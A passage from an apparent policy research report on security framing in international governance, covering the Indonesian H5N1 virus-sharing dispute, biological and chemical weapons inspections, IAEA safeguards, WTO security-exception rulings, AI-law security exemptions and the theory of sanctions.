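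The rival explanation is that Indonesia was protesting against an unfair system and would have done so even if nobody had called the virus a security threat. Fidler notes that experts had recognized the shortage of vaccines for poor countries before the dispute began. Unfairness explains the complaint better than its timing, since Indonesia had put up with the inequality for years. Fear of a pandemic made it much more dangerous to be last to get vaccines and made the samples much more valuable. The two explanations together therefore account for the dispute better than either does alone.

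Fear alone was not enough to make governments withhold samples, however. Elbe points out that no other government formally refused to share them, including those that loudly supported Indonesia, and that none did so during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. One likely reason is that H1N1 spread too fast for any one country to control access to it. Similarly, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, Brazilian law on sharing the benefits of biological resources held up access to Zika virus samples in 2016, but this stopped mattering once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could get it.

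Indonesian politics mattered too. Some Indonesian officials told a researcher that Supari was using the dispute to distract attention from other failures, and standing up to the West was popular. *The securitisation of avian influenza* (Curley and Herington, 2011) compares Indonesia with Vietnam and likewise stresses that domestic politics affects whether a disease becomes a security issue. *Avian influenza, 'viral sovereignty', and the politics of health security in Indonesia* (2014) argues that governments in the region invoke sovereignty selectively, so a general attachment to it explains less than it seems to.

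Supari used threat framing too, accusing the United States of taking samples to develop biological weapons, a charge Elbe calls outlandish. She also wanted to evict a US Navy laboratory that she suspected of sending viruses out of the country, and it later closed.

### Criticism and gifts

Foreign officials tried both reputational pressure and rewards. Margaret Chan, the head of WHO, told its annual assembly in May 2007 that countries that withheld the virus would fail the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on reporting outbreaks. The US delegation said these countries would be breaking the law.

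The legal argument was weaker than these statements suggested. The revised regulations did not take effect until June 2007, and they require states to provide "public health information" without expressly mentioning samples. Fidler says this duty could be read to include samples, because reporting a dangerous outbreak makes little sense without the samples needed to assess it, but "information" could also mean only facts and knowledge, not biological material. Indonesia also appealed to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their genetic resources. Fidler doubts that the convention applies, because it is meant to conserve such resources and governments want to eradicate this virus.

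Criticizing Indonesia had little effect, partly because it cared more about what other developing countries thought. Many of them took its side, and in May 2008 it won the support of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had well over a hundred members.

Offering Indonesia rewards had failed to end the standoff before the assembly met. In February 2007, WHO offered the country a better laboratory and as much vaccine as it needed. Supari turned the offer down because she did not want her country to depend on charity. The next month, the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help Indonesia and five other countries produce and stockpile vaccines. Indonesia wanted a rule that entitled every supplier of viruses to a share of the benefits. The United States opposed any formal link between supplying viruses and receiving benefits. Its health secretary, Mike Leavitt, wrote that "world health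 should not be the subject of barter".

### The 2011 framework

In May 2007, WHO's members agreed to negotiate fairer terms. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* reports that Indonesia resumed some virus sharing that September, but the central dispute continued. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* records that members unanimously adopted a settlement in May 2011.

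The settlement is a nonbinding resolution that works through binding contracts, a design that Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, traces to pressure from developing countries. It has three main parts:

- Countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic with the WHO network, under a standard agreement.
- A manufacturer that wants the viruses signs a second agreement with WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that a vaccine maker typically promises WHO at least 10% of its output during a pandemic, or reserves that share for sale at affordable prices.
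- Companies that use the network pay for preparedness in countries that need help. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* puts their contribution at $28 million a year.

This comes close to what Hansen calls rearticulation, because the parties dealt with the grievance behind the dispute. Indonesia got the formal link that the United States had resisted.

The framework does not fully explain the return to sharing, since Indonesia had already resumed some of it four years earlier and the sense of alarm had begun to fade in 2008. Sharing also remained incomplete. In 2016, the head of a review group said the benefits side seemed to be working well but countries needed to share more viruses (IP-Watch, *WHA framework on pandemic flu preparedness praised vaccine production still short*, 2016). *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts that WHO has enough bargaining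 power to get developing countries the benefits they expected. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to the coronavirus that caused the next pandemic.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

After Covid-19, WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other diseases. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. But they left the hardest part, the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits, for an annex. No country can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex, according to the Pan American Health Organization.

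Negotiators started work in July 2025 but did not finish by the assembly of May 2026, which gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two plans they discussed in July 2025. The African countries' plan would leave samples and data under the control of the countries that supply them and require companies to accept binding obligations early on. The European Union's plan would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and offer several ways to get access. Both plans include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample so that others can trace it.

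In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts for the Pandemic Agreement's pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that strict terms from the earliest stage of research could slow the work, burden small companies and lead users to avoid the system. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that negotiators were also still discussing whether to leave out influenza viruses, which have their own framework. When another round ended on 13 November 2026, the members said they aimed to finish the PABS annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

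The United States is not part of these talks. It left WHO in January 2026, mainly citing the organisation's handling of Covid-19 and the size of American contributions.

The deadlock supports the unequal-access explanation of the Indonesian dispute. The delegates argue mostly about fairness, ownership and contracts and use little of the emergency language of 2005, yet they are stuck on nearly the same question. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Indonesia said at the November meeting that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Supari had made the same point almost twenty years earlier.

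There is also a dispute about which economic tool would work. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that controlling samples gives countries little leverage because companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere. He would have governments enforce benefit-sharing when they authorize and buy the finished products, a step no manufacturer can avoid. Pakistan's delegate answered the first point in November, saying that a pathogen being available somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Brazil's experience with Zika suggests that Love is right about leverage, but his remedy depends on governments of rich markets being willing to use their power to benefit other countries.

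### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the world learned of it from defectors, not through the treaty.

In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol to fill this gap. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant facilities, accepted visits to check the declarations, and faced investigations if another member suspected a violation. On 25 July 2001, the US government rejected the draft and said no amendment could make it acceptable.

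American officials had three main objections to the protocol. They said it would not catch cheats, because a weapons programme could hide in a small laboratory that looked like any other. They said inspectors could learn what the United States could defend itself against, and so what it could not. They also feared for the commercial secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies, the objection that Wasil and colleagues mention.

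Supporters replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating riskier, not to prove a country innocent. A state with a secret laboratory would have to lie in its declaration, and other states could then ask for an investigation. Supporters also complained that the United States had pushed for weaker visits during the talks and then called the result weak. To protect secrets, the host country would have had a say in what visitors saw. British officials had held practice inspections at pharmaceutical plants and concluded that companies could protect sensitive information.

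The American reasons are consistent, because inspectors could miss a weapon in a hidden laboratory and still learn a company's methods, or a gap in the country's defences, at a declared one. This is an especially bad case of the trade-off between transparency and security. The worry about biodefence also had a real basis. Six weeks after the rejection, journalists revealed that US agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, some of which critics thought came close to breaking the convention.

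The United States rejected the draft before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and before someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists that autumn, so the alarm that followed can't have caused the decision. The alarm didn't reverse it either. In December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

Governments have since reopened the question of how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but have not settled it. In 2022, members set up a working group whose subjects include verification. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system.

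The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so members can do little about a suspected violation except consult each other and then complain to the UN Security Council. Russia tried both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The consultations ended without agreement. Russia then asked the Council to set up an investigation, and only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Nobody had the authority to inspect the laboratories, so governments mostly judged the accusation by who had made it.

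### Inspections that protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the kind of inspections that the United States refused for biology, even though chemical companies have valuable secrets too. Its 193 members declare certain chemicals and plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at about 12 hours' notice, and the treaty does not allow the other member to refuse.

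Negotiators made challenge inspections tolerable through managed access. The host may put away confidential papers, cover equipment, turn off computer screens and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it has to make a reasonable effort to show them in another way that it is complying. The treaty also has an annex on confidentiality, and the OPCW can discipline staff who leak information.

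Chemical companies supported the chemical weapons treaty, advised its negotiators and took part in trial inspections. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join, so American manufacturers would have lost sales if the Senate had refused to ratify it. These restrictions gave countries an economic incentive to join a security treaty, and they operated before anyone had broken its rules. By contrast, the main American drug industry association opposed routine visits under the biological protocol.

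A 1998 US law, however, lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. This is the second form of withdrawal, exempting security matters, and it seems to conflict with the treaty. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the president's power to refuse one went untested in that time.

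### Nuclear safeguards and assistance

Since 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has helped its members use nuclear technology for power, medicine and agriculture, and has inspected nuclear sites to check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Wasil and colleagues see the assistance as an incentive to take part, and they find a smaller incentive of the same kind at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which supports peaceful uses of chemistry.

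Neither body begins with punishment. The table shows the usual order of steps, though governments can skip some of them.

| Step | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Staff question gaps in a declaration, and members can ask each other for explanations | Inspectors compare a state's records with their own measurements and ask about differences |
| Closer inspection | Challenge inspection at a member's request, or an investigation of alleged use | Special inspection, or wider access if the state has accepted additional rules |
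| Decision by members | The 41-member council asks the state to correct the problem, and the full conference can suspend its rights | The 35-member board finds noncompliance, demands a remedy and can suspend assistance |
| Referral | UN General Assembly and Security Council, in grave cases | UN Security Council and General Assembly |

The OPCW used most of its compliance procedures on Syria. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus, and gave up the weapons it declared. OPCW staff spent years asking about gaps in the declaration. In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017, and the council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights.

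The suspension had no visible effect on the Syrian government, and Russia had used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from the stronger penalty of sanctions. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors in.

Members used the economic penalties against Iran. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites there in 2002. IAEA inspectors investigated, and the agency's board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in early 2006. Sanctions followed, and in 2007 the board suspended or limited about twenty IAEA aid projects in Iran. In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions.

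The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues point out that Iran at first kept to the deal's limits, as the IAEA confirmed, and began to exceed them as the sanctions grew heavier. A state has little reason to comply if the penalty continues either way.

In June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency again found Iran in noncompliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and other targets the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and Iranian officials accused it of facilitating the attacks. Whether or not the charge was fair, other governments will have noticed that accepting inspectors had not protected Iran from attack.

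### Why the outcomes differ

Ease of verification explains part of the difference. Inspectors can measure nuclear material and concentrate on a small number of large plants. Chemical plants are far more common, but the chemical weapons treaty lists which chemicals matter and in what quantities. Biological research has no equally useful measure, because a laboratory may need only a small amount of material and can do the same work for medicine or for weapons.

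Managed access protects secrets best when the inspectors' question is narrow. A chemical plant can show that it isn't making a listed chemical without revealing its whole process. It is harder to show that a biological laboratory has no hostile purpose, because the evidence is in its research plans. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes similar work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on US help with nuclear safety in Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because each risked exposing sensitive information.

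Industry support is harder to treat as a separate cause. Chemical companies backed the chemical weapons treaty partly because its inspections seemed bearable and staying out would have cost them money. With a better inspection method or a similar trade rule, drug companies might have been less hostile to the biological weapons protocol.

Agreement among the great powers may matter most. According to a comparison that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible about two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. But that treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the great powers were mostly agreeing to inspections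 of other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for rules that bind everyone. It came after the Cold War, and after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons.

Disputes between great powers can stop inspections even when the inspection methods are good. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Inspections had already stopped by then, although the weapons were no harder to count than before.

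Security framing can't explain why the US government accepted inspections for chemical weapons in 1997 but refused them for biological weapons in 2001, because it regarded both as grave security threats at the time. The change of president in between complicates the comparison, but Republicans and Democrats had both worked on the chemical treaty. The influenza dispute is the only case here in which a change of framing plausibly changed how governments behaved, and even there it worked by making an old inequality matter more.

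There are very few cases and at least four possible causes. The chemical treaty had nearly all the advantages and the biological protocol nearly none, so comparing them can't show which advantage was decisive. The cases are also unrepresentative. Wasil and colleagues chose five existing security agreements, which leaves out the fields where governments never concluded one. Scholars study the Indonesian dispute because sharing broke down, and write much less about the many countries that were equally short of vaccine and kept sending samples.

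## Security exceptions in treaties and trade rulings

The US president's power to refuse chemical weapons inspections comes from a domestic law. Trade negotiators have usually written such powers into the treaty itself. A security exception is a clause that lets a state depart from its treaty obligations in order to protect its security interests. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law.

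Governments have argued for more than seventy years about who decides whether this exception applies. Some say it is self-judging, meaning that only the state invoking it can decide. If they are right, a government can escape almost any trade rule by calling its policy a security measure.

### Article XXI clause by clause

The article has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.
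- Paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to (i) nuclear materials or (ii) trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, or the member must take it (iii) "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".
- Paragraph (c) lets a member carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, for example by applying sanctions that the Security Council has ordered.

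The dispute is about the words "which it considers" in paragraph (b). On a narrow reading, a government decides only whether its action is necessary. On a wider one, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also decides whether there is an emergency, and nobody can overrule it.

When American officials drafted the security exception in 1947, they disagreed about who should interpret it. The War Department's representative wanted each country to interpret it for itself. Other members of the delegation feared that some countries would use security as a pretext and ruin the whole agreement. The delegation voted in favor of some outside review. *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first WTO ruling to interpret the exception, draws on a study of the delegation's internal records.

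Foreign delegates had similar worries. A Dutch delegate asked whether his country could treat the unsigned peace treaties as an emergency and protect its farmers on that ground. The American delegate replied that the text had to allow real security measures without being so broad that countries could use it for commercial ends.

### From Czechoslovakia to Nicaragua

Czechoslovakia brought the first complaint in 1949, a year after communists took power there. It said that American export controls discriminated against it. The American delegate answered that the controls were highly selective, and gave the value of licences his government had approved for electrical equipment and machinery. GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Czechoslovakia replied that the decision was invalid and misinterpreted the agreement.

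Two years later, the United States asked to end all GATT obligations between the two countries, complaining that Czechoslovakia had jailed American citizens and confiscated their property. The members let each government suspend its obligations to the other. The United States restored normal tariffs on Czechoslovak goods in 1990, after communist rule ended.

Congress, meanwhile, had restricted dairy imports in a defence law that borrowed its wording from Article XXI. Denmark's delegate agreed with a Canadian remark that national security seemed to have little to do with cheese. American officials didn't defend the measure, and one had warned Congress that other countries would copy the excuse to keep out American farm products. In 1952, GATT's members authorised the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour in return, the only retaliation they ever approved. They renewed the permission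 every year until 1959. GATT's members could therefore authorise an economic penalty against a measure labelled as security, though the penalty didn't quickly end the restrictions.

Governments rarely invoked the security exception over the following decades, and mostly in wars or acute crises. Sweden stretched the exception furthest in 1975, when it limited imports of shoes and boots, arguing that it needed its own shoe industry in case of war. Other members doubted this, and in 1977 Sweden announced that it would lift the limits on leather and plastic shoes.

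During the Falklands War of 1982, the European Communities, Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina and said they needed nobody's approval. Argentina asked for a formal interpretation of Article XXI. The members agreed only that governments should tell each other about such measures as fully as possible, and that the governments affected kept their rights.

When the United States imposed an embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, it accepted a panel on the understanding that the panel would not judge its security claim. The panel concluded that it could not rule either way on whether the United States had breached its obligations. The United States lifted the embargo in 1990, after Nicaraguan voters replaced the government it opposed.

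Governments may have been less restrained than the small number of disputes suggests. Until 1989, a state could block the creation of a panel to hear a complaint against it, so its trading partners had less reason to complain.

### Russia and Ukrainian transit

In 2014, Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Russia later restricted Ukrainian goods that crossed its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From January 2016, trucks and trains carrying these goods had to enter Russia from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, instead of directly from Ukraine. From July, Russia banned the transit of many goods without special permission.

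Ukraine took the case to the WTO. Russia answered that Article XXI was self-judging and that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review Russia's invocation of the article.

The panel disagreed with both. It wrote that the clause is not an "incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". Its test divides the decisions between the panel and the state:

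1. The panel decides whether there was a war or other emergency. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels are not enough.
2. The panel checks that the state acted during the emergency.
3. The state chooses its own essential security interests, but it has to do so in good faith and explain them. It has to explain more if the emergency is far removed from armed conflict.
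4. The panel asks whether the measure is at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.
5. The state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia passed this test with little explanation. It described the emergency as a "hypothetical" situation and pointed to a Ukrainian trade report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea. That was enough because the UN General Assembly had recognised the armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia.

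The panel treated responsibility for the emergency as irrelevant, so Russia could rely on a crisis that it had done much to create. Ukraine argued that Russia was really punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel called this only a partial explanation, since Ukraine's turn towards the EU was closely connected to the crisis.

Ukraine did not appeal, and the WTO's members adopted the report in April 2019. Russia won the case, although the panel rejected its argument that nobody could review its security claim.

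In 2020, a panel applied the same steps to Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar. It accepted that Saudi Arabia could keep a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible security reason for refusing to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two governments ended the case in 2022 after restoring relations.

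### American steel tariffs and Hong Kong labels

In March 2018, the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium from most countries, under a law on imports that threaten national security. Defence Secretary James Mattis had written that the military needed only about 3% of American production of each metal. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye pursued complaints.

The United States argued that it alone could judge its security interests, and it also submitted evidence that the world had too much capacity to make steel and aluminum. In December 2022, the panels found that this excess capacity was not an emergency in international relations. In the WTO's report on China's complaint (2022), the panel also found that exempting countries such as Australia and South Korea from the tariffs discriminated against other members. It recommended that the United States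 bring the tariffs into line with its obligations.

The United States appealed and kept the tariffs. The appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The European Union, Canada and Mexico had already withdrawn their complaints after reaching agreements with the United States. In 2025, the second Trump administration raised both tariffs to 50% for most countries.

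The security label made a legal difference even though the defence failed. China had retaliated with its own tariffs, arguing that the American ones were really safeguards, which are temporary protection against a surge of imports. Under WTO rules, countries harmed by safeguards can sometimes retaliate without waiting for a ruling. The panel on China's complaint held that the safeguard rules did not apply, because the United States had sought to justify its tariffs under Article XXI. In August 2023, another panel ruled that China's retaliation was illegal. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* counts that ruling as the first American win in the series after four losses. China appealed too.

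In 2020, after China imposed a security law on Hong Kong, the United States required goods made there to carry the label "China". The WTO panel in *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022) found that this treated Hong Kong's goods worse than those of other places. It held that an emergency under the security exception must be something close to a breakdown in relations, and noted that the United States and Hong Kong still traded and cooperated in many fields.

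In *WTO rejects US 'Made in China' labeling on Hong Kong goods*, Hürriyet Daily News quotes an American trade spokesperson saying the government did not intend to remove the labeling requirement. The United States appealed in January 2023.

### Appeals into the void

WTO members adopt a panel's report automatically unless they all object or one of the parties appeals. An appeal delays adoption until the Appellate Body has ruled. The Appellate Body should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. From 2017, the United States blocked every new appointment, complaining that the body had exceeded its mandate. By December 2019, only one member was left, and that member's term ended a year later.

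An appeal filed now therefore stays pending indefinitely. Without an adopted ruling, the losing state has no duty to change its measure, and the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void." By emptying the Appellate Body, the United States has in effect restored the veto that losing states had under the old GATT system.

*Into the Void* (Naidu 2026), a paper from an organisation of developing countries, counts more than thirty such appeals, over half of them by developing countries. In February 2026, the United States blocked a proposal by 130 members to fill the vacancies, as it had done at 94 earlier meetings. Since 2020, some members, including the European Union and China but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves.

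Security framing does not explain the Appellate Body's paralysis well. American complaints about the body began before the steel and Hong Kong cases, and many concerned ordinary trade issues, such as how it reviewed duties on goods sold below cost.

### China's complaint about chips

On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, China challenged American controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. Its request for consultations, *United States – Measures on Certain Semiconductor and Other Products* (2022), began the compulsory first stage of a WTO case, in which the governments try to settle the dispute themselves.

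According to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*, an American spokesperson told Reuters that the WTO was not the right forum for national security. Taiwan asked to join the talks because its companies earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue. In its reply, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reserved its position on national security.

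A complainant may normally ask for a panel after 60 days. China does not appear to have done so, which would leave the case at the consultation stage. China may have seen little point in winning a ruling that the United States could block by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. China also restricts some of its own exports on security grounds, including metals used in chips, so a narrow reading of Article XXI could hurt it later.

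The steel and Hong Kong rulings would give limited help to a panel ruling on chips, because they depended on whether there was an emergency. The United States could instead rely on clause (ii) and argue that chips indirectly supply China's armed forces. That clause does not require an emergency, and the panels in the earlier WTO cases did not need to decide how broadly it applies.

### A moral defence for tax credits

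The United States invoked another exception in a case that a panel decided on 30 January 2026. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered a bonus tax credit to clean-energy projects that used only American iron and steel and met a minimum share of American components. For most projects, that minimum rises from 40% to 55%. China complained that the bonus discriminated against imports.

The United States did not dispute this. It relied entirely on an exception for measures that protect public morals, arguing that China had come to dominate the industry through unfair competition, theft, coercion and forced labour.

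The panel looked for evidence that lawmakers had acted for moral reasons. It read the law and statements by senators and cabinet members, and found references to energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. Zhou (2026) notes in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* that the panel did not treat concerns labelled as economic or security matters as moral ones.

The design of the credits did not fit the moral argument either. A project that used Chinese steel lost only the bonus, not the basic credit, and the same was true of steel from Japan or Canada. China also submitted executive orders in which the US government sought "dominance" in energy and AI. Because of these and other American policies, the panel doubted that Americans regarded all government interference in markets as immoral.

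A government that invokes Article XXI faces a much lighter test of its motives. Once a panel has found an emergency, it asks for good faith and a plausible connection between the measure and the emergency, and does not search the record for officials' main motive. A successful defence therefore shows what the government claimed and the panel accepted, but little about whether officials believed the claim. Officials may also have been sincere even if the defence fails, because people can honestly fear a danger that falls short of the legal definition.

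The United States appealed the tax credit ruling on 23 February to the Appellate Body, which is no longer functioning, so it had no duty to follow the panel's recommendation to withdraw the credits by 1 October. It had escaped the steel and Hong Kong rulings in the same way. The United States used a moral defence in the tax credit case and a security defence in the other two, but the outcome was the same, so the security label probably didn't make the rulings ineffective. The lack of a working Appellate Body is enough to explain all three outcomes.

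One part of the tax credit dispute did involve the security exception. The same law denied a separate credit for electric cars if a "foreign entity of concern" was in the supply chain. The United States expressly called this rule a matter of national security in USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025). Congress ended the car credit before the panel could rule, and China dropped that claim.

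Governments do not always invoke security when it might be convenient. In February 2026, as Naidu recounts, the United States put a 10% surcharge on nearly all imports and defended it under GATT's clause on balance-of-payments problems rather than its security exception.

### The proposal to end review

The United States now wants WTO members to declare Article XXI fully self-judging. Under its proposal in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether there was an emergency. A panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. The United States argues that litigation is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security.

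The steel and Hong Kong cases seem to support that argument but are poor tests of it, because the United States could avoid the rulings without legal penalty. Davies argues in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* that neither the article's text nor its context supports the American position. The vote within the American delegation in 1947 also counts against it. Naidu makes the more practical objection that only powerful countries could use such freedom to protect their industries, while weaker ones would still have to defend theirs under the ordinary exceptions. The support of three-quarters of the members would be enough to adopt the American interpretation.

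The Biden administration had already proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024, but it said that a country harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" complaint. The complainant argues that the measure took away benefits it had reason to expect and asks for a rebalancing of trade concessions, without having to show that anyone broke a rule. The American delegate had described much the same remedy in 1947.

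IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) notes that the newer proposal does not mention this remedy and asks whether the Trump administration still supports it. The remedy would let a government keep a security measure without justifying it, though the government might lose trade benefits as a result. If the remedy were dropped, other members would have no recourse through the WTO.

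### Exemptions written in advance

A government does not need to invoke an exception if negotiators have already left its security activities out of the rules. This form of withdrawal draws less attention because it produces no complaint or ruling. The 1997 Kyoto climate talks and two recent texts on AI show how much the wording of these exclusions can vary.

| Text | What it leaves out | What remains covered |
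|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, with a decision from the same conference | Fuel for international flights and shipping, and emissions from "multilateral operations" under the UN Charter, which "shall not be included in national totals" | Most fuel that armed forces burn at home, for example at bases and in training |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Systems that also have civilian uses, and most police uses |
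| Council of Europe convention on AI, Article 3 | "Matters relating to national defence", and, if a party chooses, activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | Other uses of AI by public authorities and companies |

The American armed forces had pressed for the Kyoto exemptions. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the US delegation, told the Senate in 1998 that the negotiators worked with the Defense Department to protect the country's military role abroad. But the rule on international fuel also covered airliners and cargo ships, so it was only partly a security exemption. The United States never ratified the protocol, so the concessions did not secure its participation.

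Governments still had to report the excluded emissions separately. They left the exemption out of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which partly reversed it on paper. But reporting rules let countries combine figures to protect military information, which makes the figures harder for outsiders to check. Two British groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that armed forces produce about 5.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

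The AI exemptions follow divisions of authority that are much older than current fears about the technology. The EU's founding treaties already leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has excluded national defence from its work since it was founded in 1949. So the exemptions would probably have appeared in some form even if nobody had called AI a security threat.

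However, governments widened the EU exemption during the negotiations. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, excluded only systems for military purposes. In 2022, the member states added defence and national security. That change is better evidence that security concerns affected the text, though it does not show whether governments were worried about AI in particular or were protecting their existing powers.

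The word "exclusively" narrows the EU exemption. If an army lends a military system to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to that use. The Council of Europe's phrase "related to" is looser, and a party could use it to exempt a system that also has other purposes. The convention does state that exempt security activities should respect international law and democratic institutions.

Neither text stops governments from regulating commercial uses of a technology that their armed forces also use. But a company can sell similar systems to a hospital and an intelligence agency, and the EU Act gives regulators no right to inspect how the agency uses a system reserved for national security.

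## Statistical and experimental studies of sanctions, shaming and secrecy

Most of the disputes described so far are famous, and famous disputes may be a poor guide to how often penalties work. Statistical studies can compare dozens or thousands of cases, including many that attracted little attention. They measure whether two states are rivals, how much a violation endangers other countries, and who knows about it, but few measure security framing directly. The factors they do measure may explain why some penalties failed when people would otherwise blame security framing.

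### Sanctions against rivals and allies

In August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. The sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it gave up none of Kuwait until a US-led coalition drove its army out. A year later, the US government held back $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the election of June 1992. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to a freeze.

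In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the American political scientist Daniel Drezner uses this pair of cases to ask why the milder pressure achieved more. One demand was harder to meet, since giving up a conquered country is a bigger step than pausing construction, but Drezner thinks the relationship between the two governments matters too. A government that expects many future disputes with the country imposing sanctions (the sender) fears that giving in now will strengthen its opponent and invite new demands. An ally of the sender has less reason to worry about such relative gains.

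Suppose the target of sanctions would lose 10 by resisting and 6 by making the concession the sender wants. If it considers only its own losses, it gives in. Now suppose the sender would gain 6 from the concession and the target counts that gain as an equal loss to itself. Giving in then counts as a loss of 12, so the target refuses. It would switch from yielding to refusing once it gave the sender's gain about two-thirds as much weight as its own loss.

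The same way of counting makes the sender keener to impose sanctions. Suppose they cost the sender 4. A sender that considers only its own losses has no reason to impose them unless it expects a concession. A sender that counts the target's loss of 10 as its own gain comes out 6 ahead even if the target never yields. (The target, for its part, can take comfort in the sender's loss of 4, which makes it more willing to hold out.) Rivals should therefore sanction each other often and get little for it. Drezner's predictions also depend on how much more the sanctions would hurt the target than the sender:

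| Cost of sanctions | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher for the target | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Only slightly higher for the target | No attempt at sanctions | Minor concessions |

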